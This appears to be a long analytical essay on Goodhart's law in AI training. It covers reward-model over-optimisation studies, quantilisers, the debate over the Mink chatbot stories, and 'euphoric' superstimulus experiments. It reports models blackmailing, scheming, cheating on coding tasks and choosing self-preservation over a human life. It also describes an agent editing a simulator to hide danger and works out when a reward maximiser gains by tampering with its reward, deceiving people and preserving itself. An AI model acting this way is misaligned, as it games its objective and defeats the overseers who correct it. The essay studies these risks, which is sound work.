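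Suppose value and error are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If an outcome scores 4, value and error had equal chances of contributing any given amount, so on average each contributed 2. The expected value is half the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula. When both means are zero and both distributions are normal, it becomes

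E[V | score = s] = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)),

where V is value and X is error. If the error has three times the variance of the value, an outcome delivers a quarter of what its score promises.

Selection still helps in this case. The best-scoring of 1,000 random outcomes has an average score of about 4.6 and an average value of 2.3. For the best-scoring of a million, the averages are 6.9 and 3.4. The designers always get less value than the score indicates, but they get more as optimisation increases.

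When value and error are both normally distributed, extremes are so rare that a high total most likely combines moderate amounts of both. Fewer than 1% of normally distributed outcomes that are at least 4 standard deviations above the mean reach 5. Heavy tails change this because they shrink more slowly than any exponential curve, as the tail of financial returns does. Suppose value is still normal, but the chance that the error exceeds t is 1/t³. The error then has a one in a thousand chance of exceeding 10, while value has a chance of about one in 10²³. Almost every outcome that scores above 10 therefore does so because of error.

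Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They assume that value and error are independent, that value has a finite mean, that the error is subexponential (slightly stronger than heavy-tailed), and that the tail of value is sufficiently thinner than the tail of the error. Then, as the threshold t rises,

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V].

An optimiser can select for ever higher scores and still get outcomes no better than average. But if the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit as the score rises.

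They prove a similar result about a common safeguard. Developers often penalise a model during training for moving away from the original model, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each answer. Suppose one answer scores a million points, and training raises the model's chance of giving it from one in ten million to one in 100,000. The average score goes up by almost 10, but the KL divergence is below 0.0001 because the two models behave the same way nearly all the time. With heavy-tailed error, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score for an arbitrarily small penalty, without any gain in value.

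It isn't clear that today's reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, partly on 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a language model, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A model that produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would incur a large KL penalty and raise its average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and later reward models may behave differently.

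"Catastrophic" is also a misleading word. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the essay that introduced these results, pointed out that getting no more value than you would without optimisation isn't very bad, since it leaves people where they started. One author replied that the word was borrowed from "catastrophic forgetting", a standard term in machine learning, and that independent errors can't produce a worse result. Active harm requires high scores to go with low value.

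That case is more plausible for substitutes. Another commenter on the essay noted that smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but stop doing so in a world with far more inanimate copies of humans than humans. The error is concentrated on one kind of outcome, so it isn't random noise.

Even light-tailed errors can do damage if they depend on value. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, value is standard normal. The proxy has no error when value is above 1 or below −1, but in the ordinary range between them it has a normal error with variance 4. The proxy is right on average at every level of value and exactly right about the best outcomes. Yet nearly all the extreme scores come from ordinary outcomes with large errors, so hard selection misses the best ones. (The paper gives the expected value in the limit as 0. It should be 1, the top of the ordinary range, but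 the point survives.)

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an even smaller example, with three possible answers to one prompt. A is acceptable to degree 0.9 and gets a reward of 0.62. B is acceptable to degree 0.6 and gets 0.48. C is the least acceptable, at 0.4, but a spurious feature raises its reward to 0.64. The model produces A and B 49% of the time each and C only 2% of the time, so reward and acceptability have a correlation of about 0.88, and the proxy would look reliable to anyone who checked it on typical answers. Suppose the developer then draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-n.

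| Answers drawn | Chance that C wins | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 35 | 51% | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 200 | 98% | 0.64 | 0.41 |

A little selection improves the answers because it removes B. Much more selection finds C, and the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse.

### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

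The examples so far assume that the bad outcome has a high score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how this can happen when the score leaves out something a person cares about. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force tradeoffs between them. A robot is given a proxy that rises with some of these attributes and omits at least one. If its optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources to increase one in the proxy.

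That may be harmless if the lowest level isn't very low. The main theorem gives the conditions under which any incomplete proxy eventually brings the person's utility below any level one cares to name:

- The proxy stays fixed and the robot keeps pushing it towards its maximum.
- Going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad for the person. (Formally, for every utility level, the set of feasible states at or above that level is compact.)
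- At least one ignored attribute can fall far enough.

Their illustration is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because these are easier to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total utility of 16. As the system shifts resources to the proxy, all four attributes reach 5 and utility peaks at 20. The system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the others are 0, which lowers utility to 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1. The loss in utility is small only because the ignored attributes can't fall below 0.

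A sedated population fits the same pattern if the proxy measures contentment and omits freedom, relationships and everything else that sedation takes away. The best-scoring outcome will leave out those goods, even if the designers value them, whenever they use resources that could produce more contentment.

A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that the theorem is unsurprising because it assumes that attributes always compete for resources. In practice, improving one thing people care about often improves another. A recommender that showed people better videos, for example, might raise both revenue and well-being. This is a good reason to expect early optimisation to help, but such gains eventually run out, and the theorem is about what happens after that. Real systems may not get that far before somebody changes the proxy.

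Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the person keeps updating the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most, each step can improve things. For this to work, the robot must not waste resources or interfere with the updates, and it must change the world slowly compared with the person's reactions. If the robot may waste resources in the worst possible way, the person can guarantee no better result than switching it off immediately and gaining nothing.

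A proxy can also fail by giving a small reward for a means to the goal. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the final goal brings an enormous reward but is followed by a very long time in an ordinary state. An agent that maximises its average reward over time therefore does better to stay at the intermediate step and collect a small reward there forever.

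### Over-optimisation in language models

Researchers can observe this in language models. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the cost of human judges by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, to compare pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons. They then optimised answers for high proxy scores, either by picking the highest-scoring of n answers (best-of-n) or by reinforcement learning, and checked how the gold model scored the results.

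The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, a simple formula fitted the gold score:

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. The team chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. A larger model writing the answers didn't over-optimise more. And since independent normal errors can't make the gold score fall, the proxies must have had errors of some other kind. Gao and colleagues mostly blamed answers unlike any the proxy had seen in training.

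Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar decline in quality, as judged by GPT-4, when models are trained directly on human preferences.

The effect persists in more recent training methods. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. During training, a cheap AI judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, while a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much graded answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. The training judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. On science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about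 46%. The models seemed to have learned templates, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary whatever the content.

The stronger judge can also be wrong, but Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias would shift its whole curve up or down, not make it fall while the other judge's curve rises. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly notes that a proxy which adds the same constant to every score does no harm, because it still ranks everything correctly. The paper also warns that, depending on the errors, true quality may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

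*Better Call Reward* (2026) measures the accuracy of a legal reasoning model, so it doesn't rely on a second judge. Training lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points on 320 test cases. The model got 141 cases wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 that it had previously got wrong. The substitute for a correct answer was one that looked like a lawyer's. The model's answers became 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon, and the paper's measure of how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

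More feedback increases the gain developers can achieve, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the 2022 experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. If this relationship holds, doubling a gain that was limited by data requires raising M to its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. It also implies that developers should increase K only about as fast as log M, because they miss improvements if K is too small and risk over-optimising if it is too large.

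These experiments are good evidence that optimising a learned proxy in ordinary training produces easy substitutes, even without any plan by the model. But most of these substitutes are of the mildest kind, such as padding, templates and jargon, which act on the judge's verdict. The models could only write text and couldn't alter the people or build new ones, so the results can't show how those options would compare.

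### Limits on optimisation

Moderate optimisation usually helps, so an obvious remedy is to stop early. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give this idea a theoretical basis. They consider an AI that knows its environment well and maximises a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. In one example, a coding agent runs the software for an energy grid, and the proxy penalises outages. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then edits the simulator that would have revealed the danger, which an incompetent agent couldn't have done.

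They prove that, under certain conditions, a safe proxy would need an impractical amount of information about what people want. The designers would have to identify one safe outcome and enough alternatives, perhaps millions or billions, to cover every case in which the AI can't reach it. The main theorem assumes that the goodness of one outcome gives no information about the goodness of any other. An extension allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. This is probably too pessimistic, since anyone who objects to sedating the population can be expected to object to electrodes too. Their companion result, "Goldilocks' Law", is that even a proxy with very little information can improve on the starting point if the AI's optimisation is weak enough, but it doesn't give developers a way to work out where to stop.

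Telling the AI instead that a good enough result will do can still fail, as Arbital explains. Suppose a full cauldron scores 1 and anything else scores 0. An AI that maximises its expected score can still raise the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building extra machines to refill the cauldron. An AI that accepts any plan with a 99.9% chance of success has no such incentive, but nothing stops it from accepting the flood, which also fills the cauldron. If part of its planning process happens to favour extreme plans for another reason, it will choose an extreme plan.

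A quantiliser, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the search more directly. It starts with a base distribution that gives the probability of each possible action and that the designers consider fairly safe, such as the distribution of what a human professional might do. It ranks the actions by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. When q is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q gets smaller, it becomes more like a maximiser.

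The safety guarantee holds because restricting the choice to a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. If a human professional would sedate everybody once in a million cases, a quantiliser with q = 1% does so at most once in 10,000. This holds even if sedation has the highest score and nobody has noticed the flaw in the proxy. A KL penalty gives no such guarantee, since it allows a large increase in the probability of a very rare action. In the example with answers A, B and C, a quantiliser with q = 50% picks A 96% of the time and C 4% of the time. Its average acceptability is 0.88, which is better than best-of-n achieves with any number of answers. With q = 2%, it always picks C.

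So the designers have to choose q without knowing how common the bad actions are, and the guarantee is weak if the base distribution makes those actions likely. The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. If a quantiliser with q = 10% chooses each of ten steps separately, a disastrous sequence can be up to ten billion times more likely than under the base distribution.

A quantiliser's main drawback is its limited performance, because it can't make good actions much more likely than bad ones with the same base probability. If fewer than one researcher in a billion would think of a particular cure, a quantiliser with q = 0.1% will propose it less than once in a million tries. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* made the same point about a related limit, which is probably useful only when the base is already capable.

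## Why might training produce a taste for substitutes?

Unlike the optimisers in the examples so far, which pursue a score that somebody gave them, a language model has no goal written into it. Developers choose which behaviour to reward, and the training procedure, gradient descent, gradually changes the numbers inside the model to make that behaviour more likely. If the model ends up with preferences, they are whichever ones happened to produce the rewarded behaviour. A company might therefore want its users to be well, reward high ratings, and get a model that prefers a third thing that merely accompanied high ratings during training.

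### The chatbot Mink

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with four short stories about Mink, a chatbot that a fictional company trains to keep its users engaged. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* retells them. In each story, Mink becomes superintelligent and can get whatever it prefers.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents its story without complications as a toy example, because reality is unlikely to be anything like that simple. In this story, Mink prefers exactly what its training measured, which is engaged and delighted users. It puts people in cages, makes them chat day and night, and forces them to say how much fun they are having. As with Yudkowsky's forced smiles, only the AI's power has changed.

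In "One minor complication", Mink prefers synthetic partners to real ones, as some men prefer anime characters to real women. It kills everyone and talks forever to AIs it has built to be perfect company. In the toy example, people at least survive because Mink's preference requires them, but a small change in that preference removes this protection.

In "One modest complication", certain strange inputs activate Mink's detector for engagement more strongly than engagement does, much as some opioids activate the human reward system more strongly than rewarding activities do. Mink therefore spends eternity having its artificial partners send it strings like "SoLiDgOldMaGiKaRp" instead of conversing. Such a string is a superstimulus, an artificial input that triggers a preference more strongly than the natural things that shaped it.

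In the "one big complication" scenario, Mink prefers angry partners to happy ones. Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why, but compare this preference to the peacock's tail, which sexual selection produced even though it is enormous, burdensome and otherwise useless. They argue that a sensible estimate of how far preferences could drift from what evolution selected for would have excluded what happened to humans.

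Caged people, synthetic partners and odd strings all count as substitutes to Mink's detector, but angry partners don't, because an angry user would have scored badly with the company. The stories therefore support a broader claim than the worry about fake happiness. Yudkowsky and Soares expect many complications of different sizes and think nobody can predict the result. If they are right, an AI whose preferences happened to stay close to what training rewarded would want drugged or simulated people, but there is no special reason to expect that outcome over stranger ones.

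Asking Mink what it wants wouldn't help. While it is still weak, it says it wants good chats with people, because saying so keeps the company happy. It may believe this, just as a person who had never heard of opioids would honestly say that she wanted ordinary pleasures.

### Squirrels, sugar and thumbs-up ratings

Yudkowsky and Soares take their main support for the stories from biology. Their first example, in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the squirrel. Squirrels that felt a slight urge to hide nuts survived more winters, and over many generations the urge became an instinct. An instinct could evolve much more easily than the ability to plan. To hide nuts as part of a plan to have offspring in spring, a squirrel would need a brain that understood winter, food and mating, and its ancestors had to get through the winter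 long before they could have had one.

The same thing happened with human taste. Genes could connect the taste of sugar to a reward system that already existed. Connecting that system to nutrition would have required genes for a concept of health, for knowledge of which foods are healthy, and for a link between that knowledge and appetite. Sweetness was a good enough proxy while sweet things were mostly nutritious. Then people invented food technology, and the tastiest things anyone can now eat are bad for them. (The supplement concedes in a footnote that knowledge of nutrition does sometimes change what people eat.)

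Another footnote gives an example closer to Mink's odd strings. Beavers plug holes in response to the sound of running water, which keeps their dams in good repair as long as leaks make noise. Studies found that beavers ignored leaks they could see when experimenters had made the leaks silent.

Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent amplifies whatever mechanism most easily produces better-scoring behaviour, and that this mechanism may be a shallow drive. They count the tendency to flatter, which researchers have measured in chatbots, as one such drive.

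Another argument would apply even if training produced only coherent planners with long-term goals and no shallow drives. The training data still wouldn't clearly distinguish the goal of helping people from the goal of getting people to say that the AI has helped, because both goals lead to the same behaviour in nearly all the examples.

Training can slightly favour a model that aims for good ratings over one that aims to help. Imagine 1,000 training conversations. In 990 of them the most helpful answer also gets the best rating, and in the other 10 a flattering answer beats it. A model that aims to help gets the best rating 990 times, and a model that aims for ratings gets it 1,000 times. The data would favour neither goal only if the raters never made such mistakes. The model's built-in tendencies would then decide which goal it learned, as they do for the unlabelled pictures in Yudkowsky's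 dispute with Hibbard.

### Is AI training like evolution?

Critics have mostly attacked the comparison with evolution. The machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope makes one version of this objection in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* Evolution shaped a genome, the genome built a brain, and the brain then did its own learning over a lifetime. Pope estimates that billions of times more optimisation went into this learning than into the genome, and nearly all of the results disappeared when the person died. AI developers instead put most of their computing power into training one large model, which keeps what it learns. So the large gap between what evolution selected for and what people want may exist because evolution shaped minds only indirectly, whereas AI training shapes the model directly.

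Pope applies this to the standard example of ice cream in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). People like ice cream because they have eaten it and their brains rewarded them for it. On this account, this taste is an ordinary result of reward and involves no mysterious drift of goals. Pope's simple remedy for AI is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions".

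This fits Olds's rats, which sought the current only after the experimenters had given them some. But developers can follow the advice only if they can recognise bad actions, and the company unknowingly rewards a bad action in the ten conversations with flattering answers. A capable system might also prefer a substitute it has never tried, just as someone who loves honey can read a description of ice cream and go looking for some.

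Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that gradient descent can shape motives more precisely than natural selection can. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and Barnett also wrote the 2023 essay about GPT-4 and human values. A genome holds very little information compared with a brain, and none of what the brain learns, so natural selection can adjust motives only coarsely. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter in the network, so they compare it to the way a brain learns. Their example is a person who grows up in a culture that universally condemns lending at interest, and who will almost certainly condemn it too. In that case, they write, "You do get what you train for."

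*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to the work of a breeder, who has a trait in mind, looks at the animals and chooses which of them reproduce, whereas nobody chooses anything in natural selection. Dogs are much friendlier to people than wolves are, so breeding can evidently shape motives. The breeders in Yudkowsky and Soares's poultry example also got what they selected for, but the birds' welfare, which they hadn't selected for, suffered.

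These objections weaken some of the Mink stories more than others. If training shapes motives as precisely as Barnett and colleagues think, a chatbot that learned from delighted users is very unlikely to end up preferring angry ones. But precise training also fits a model more closely to the rewards it actually received, including the mistaken ones, so the better the critics' analogy is, the more the danger depends on what developers reward. A model rewarded for ratings would then care about ratings, which is all the toy example requires.

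Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement that the parallel with squirrels is only one example of how things could go wrong, and that any method of growing a superintelligence, even one with no counterpart in biology, will probably run into complications. That may be true, but without the parallel they lose most of their reason for expecting wild drift. The argument about ambiguous data doesn't depend on evolution, and it supports a preference for approval much better than one for anger or odd strings.

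### When human concepts come before motives

The story about squirrels also assumes that instincts form before understanding. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), points out that language models develop in the opposite order. In pretraining, they learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and developers reward them for good behaviour only afterwards. By then a model must already have some grasp of what people mean by helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Gradient descent can therefore use these concepts as soon as the rewards begin. Evolution could not make humans want to spread their genes in this way, because humans had no concept of genetic fitness until recently.

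Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand a concept without caring about it. He claims only that a concept present early is more likely to shape the system's motives. As evidence, he mentions that researchers who look inside models often find representations people can recognise, though he warns that researchers tend to report the ones they recognise. He is more impressed by how easily fairly basic training has produced decent behaviour, and by how well that behaviour has carried over to situations somewhat unlike those in training. He expects Yudkowsky and Soares to answer that the change that matters, from weak AI to AI that could take over, is of a different kind from these.

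In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) first found a pattern of activity inside each model that distinguishes passages about states such as contentment and relief from passages about states such as distress and dread. They then had each model describe repeated visits to two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". While the model processed the visits to one place, they added the pattern to its internal activity, a technique called steering. They then switched the steering off and asked the model where it would like to continue.

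In the stricter version, the text was the same in every condition and the steering left a trace only in the model's stored calculations. Five of the seven models still leaned towards a place with positive steering and away from one with negative steering, more strongly at larger doses. Berg and Kaiser repeated the test on one model, OLMo-2-32B, at several stages of its development. The pattern was already there after pretraining and hardly changed later, but it had almost no effect on the pretrained model's choices. The effect appeared mainly when the developers trained the model on preferences between pairs of answers.

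In this case, preference training made the model's choices depend on a concept it had acquired from human writing, roughly as Carlsmith would expect. This is only partly reassuring, because the concept was pleasantness, and being sedated may be a very good example of a pleasant state. Berg and Kaiser didn't test for honesty or helpfulness, so training may have given those concepts just as much influence.

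Carlsmith's argument applies less well to most of the substitutes in this debate, which come from the gap between real help and the appearance of help. Learning human concepts early makes a model less likely to prefer odd strings or angry partners. But "pleasing somebody" and "looking helpful" are human concepts too, and a pretrained model has them along with "helping somebody", so learning such concepts early does much less to determine which of the three it will prefer.

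Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that AI motives are already strange and will remain so in more powerful systems. He found some of the reasoning that models produced in tests for scheming "fairly creepy". He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about how much strangeness people can safely tolerate.

### The quarrel over evidence

Barnett and colleagues object that the book offers almost no evidence about real AI systems. They went through the chapter with the Mink stories and counted roughly 800 words of dialogue between two fictional aliens, more than 1,400 words about Mink and its makers, and "effectively zero" empirical research. The closest thing they found was a list in the online material of six kinds of incident that the authors attribute to alien drives:

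- Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people, scheming and writing computer worms
- Several models choosing to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic constructed
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on programming tasks
- The chatbot Grok making antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler"
- ChatGPT becoming extremely sycophantic after an update
- Chatbots driving some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide

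Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is recognisably human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They think the list fits a theory of "human drives" better than a theory of alien ones, and add that most conversations with chatbots contain no such behaviour. Carlsmith similarly thinks that when models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for understandable reasons, such as finishing a task, staying helpful or playing a certain character. He hasn't seen a worrying case of a model going rogue to pursue a really strange long-term goal.

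Yudkowsky and Soares, quoted by Barnett and colleagues, doubt that friendly conversations reveal much about a model's motives. They call language models "noisy sources of evidence" because developers trained them first to imitate people on the internet and then to be friendly. A model trained this way would say it was friendly whatever its motives were. Barnett and colleagues respond that the same reasoning could be used to suspect anybody. They give the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should take that idea seriously without some specific sign of it.

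The comparison with a colleague isn't quite fair, since people already know a lot about human motives when a colleague bakes something, and they lack that background knowledge about AI. But Yudkowsky and Soares's answer also weakens their own list of incidents. If friendliness reveals little because training instilled it, then blackmail by a system that learned from millions of human stories also reveals little. Carlsmith complains that people worried about AI often learn from the bad incidents and not from the good ones. The six incidents are weak evidence either way about whether AI has alien drives.

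Strange behaviour under strange inputs might be better evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that models act in alien ways when given jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round safety training. Barnett and colleagues dismiss this because they see no reason to expect future AIs to face environments that select inputs to make them fail. Their objection holds if an adversary chooses the inputs, but Mink chooses its own. A system that searches widely for whatever it most prefers will find its own superstimuli if it has any. The dispute then depends on whether models have superstimuli and whether they seek them out, both of which researchers can test in current models.

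### Images that outrank a cure for cancer

Researchers have since found good evidence that they exist. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues study what they call functional wellbeing, meaning behaviour that would indicate good or bad welfare in a person or an animal. They take no position on whether AI is conscious. They tested 56 language models, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #72*.

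The basic method is to make a model choose which of two experiences it prefers, for example helping a user write a medical school acceptance letter or helping one fabricate an insurance claim. After many such choices, the researchers give each experience a score so that the scores fit the choices as closely as possible. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a user sharing good personal news scored +2.30 and a user attempting a jailbreak scored −1.63, which was lower than the −1.34 for a user in a crisis.

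The team then looked for inputs with the highest possible scores, which they call euphorics. They used reinforcement learning to write text descriptions. One, for Qwen 2.5 72B, lists cosy details such as sunlight through leaves, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. For images, they could search more directly. They started with random noise and changed every pixel slightly in whichever direction raised the model's preference, repeating this for 500 steps, according to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the paper. With one Qwen model that accepts images, the score started at about −2, passed that of the best natural image at around step 75 and settled near +4.5.

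The finished images still look like noise to a person, but the models describe them as kittens, baby pandas, smiley faces, or a smiling woman with a laughing baby. When the researchers mixed 30 images with 644 text descriptions and had a model rank them all, the euphoric images ranked above 97% to 100% of the texts, including "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends". The text euphorics ranked similarly high. Models chose the euphoric string over saving a human life in what the Center for AI Safety itself calls "contrived settings".

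The images work as superstimuli, since the models ranked them above all or nearly all of the text descriptions. They are also evidence against Pope's remedy. Presumably no developer ever rewarded a model for looking at this kind of noise, so a preference can have an extreme trigger that was not rewarded in training.

But the models only stated this preference, when comparing descriptions of hypothetical events. No model gave up a life, or anything else, to get its euphoric. The images may also be ordinary adversarial examples, which cause a model to misidentify what it sees. If a network mistakes an image for a roomful of kittens, the image could score well without the network having any unusual taste.

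Ren and colleagues reply that other measures moved too, although they had optimised only the forced choices. The models' ratings of their own state rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, their writing became more cheerful, and their scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed. This shows that the images don't simply confuse the models, but the models may still be misperceiving them, because a model that perceives kittens and laughing babies would probably also write cheerfully and report a good mood. The images also have little or no effect on networks other than the one they were made for.

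### Do models go looking for them?

Ren and colleagues ran one test in which models had to act. A model saw four options that looked alike and led to euphoric images, pleasant natural images, unpleasant natural images, or images optimised to be as bad as possible. It had to try each option once and could then choose freely. Over 100 rounds, three Qwen models picked the euphoric option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, according to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The Center for AI Safety's summary of the paper calls this "strong and repetitive drug-seeking behavior".

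The models clearly learned to return to the images, so they do seek them at least sometimes. But the researchers put the images in front of them, and the models gave up nothing by choosing one. Olds measured the strength of a rat's drive by making it cross a painful grid, and this test had no comparable obstacle.

Another experiment in the paper tested more directly how much a euphoric image would influence what models do. The researchers made requests that a model ought to refuse, and presented a euphoric image as a reward, a neutral image, or a very unpleasant image as a threat. The models gave in most often with the euphoric image, but the difference was usually no more than 10 percentage points and mostly below 5. They gave in least often under the threat. If they had been bargaining for better images, the threat should have worked as well as the reward, so the images may just have made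 them more or less agreeable. Either way, the same kind of input that models ranked above a human life in a hypothetical question had little effect on their behavior in this experiment.

Berg and Kaiser gave a model, OLMo-2-32B, the means to change its own state. They exposed it to an unexplained "adjustment", which was positive or negative steering, and then offered it one tool that would reapply the adjustment and another that would remove it. They ran 200 conversations for each condition. At the full positive dose, the model reapplied the adjustment at the first opportunity in 13.5% of conversations. Models often try out a tool they know nothing about, and this one chose the adjustment in 10% of conversations even when its exposure had involved no steering, a difference well within chance.

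At the full negative dose, the model used the removal tool on about 35% of turns, compared with about 7% for steering in random directions and 4% to 5% for positive steering. In one conversation, it wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences, and called the tool in the same turn. Ren and colleagues found that models with a tool for ending conversations used it significantly more often in bad ones. On this evidence, current models avoid unpleasant states more readily than they pursue pleasant ones.

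Even the avoidance may have little to do with the model's own condition. When Berg and Kaiser changed the passages about the two zones so that someone called Maya made the visits, steering her visits moved the model's choice about as much as steering its own. The models also expected a third person, who had never been to either zone, to share the preference. They seem to have learned that a place is good or bad for anyone, not that they themselves felt better there. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, suggests in Gioino (2026), *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, that a model that seems to express feelings may be playing a character and representing what a helpful assistant would feel.

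The results could change as models improve. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, reviewed ten experiments on such states, including their own, and found that ordinary events such as repeated rejection have weaker and less consistent effects than steering. They expect the effects to become more robust as developers train models to keep a stable character and cope with setbacks on long tasks. Ren and colleagues' separate measures of wellbeing also agree more closely with one another in larger models. The three Qwen models and OLMo-2-32B have only 32 to 72 billion parameters. None of them had to abandon a task to get a euphoric or had the chance to make one, as Mink does.

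## When would a reward maximiser take control of its reward, or of the person who gives it?

None of the models in those experiments had to choose between doing a job and producing its own reward. Theorists have studied that choice in an idealised agent, the reward maximiser, which understands its situation well and does whatever it expects will bring the most reward in the long run. Whether or not real training produces such agents, the ideal case is useful because it shows which goals lead to tampering.

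### Why fixing the reward beats earning it

At step k, a reward maximiser chooses the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards,

E[R_{k+1} + R_{k+2} + … + R_m],

where R_t is the reward it receives at step t and m is the last step. The sum counts the numbers that arrive, however they come about.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and honest work earns an average of 0.8 per step. With 1,000 steps left, honest work earns 800. If the agent instead spends ten steps tampering, it earns nothing during those steps but 1 on every later step, for a total of 990. With fewer than 50 steps left, it would earn more by continuing to work, because it couldn't recover the reward lost while tampering. Everitt and colleagues note that the incentive also disappears if the reward function (the program that converts information about the world into a reward) already gives the maximum in every situation.

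Tampering may also fail. If people then shut the agent down and it earns nothing more, an attempt with 1,000 steps left is worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least 81%. An agent with worse odds does better to work honestly until they improve. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) therefore argues that the mere possibility of tampering later gives an agent strong reasons to preserve itself and deceive people now.

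### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau modelled this choice formally in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). In their model, everything the agent observes first passes through a "delusion box", which runs any program the agent writes for it. The box initially leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace them, including the reward they contain.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that reason in the same way but value different things. All four are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience and gives more weight to the simpler ones. No real computer could run it, so the results describe what an agent with a given goal would do if its reasoning were as good as possible.

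| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each observation | Yes, to set every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to feed itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently, since its own program teaches it nothing about the world |

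The reward-seeker doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and r̄ the average reward the agent expects without using it. Using the box brings at least P. Not using it brings at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if a world without a box would give perfect rewards. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

P > 1/(2 − r̄),

which is about 83% if r̄ is 0.8. The goal-seeker may need much less convincing, because success loses half its value with each step of delay. If honest success takes ten steps and the box can fake it in three, any probability above 1 in 128 is enough.

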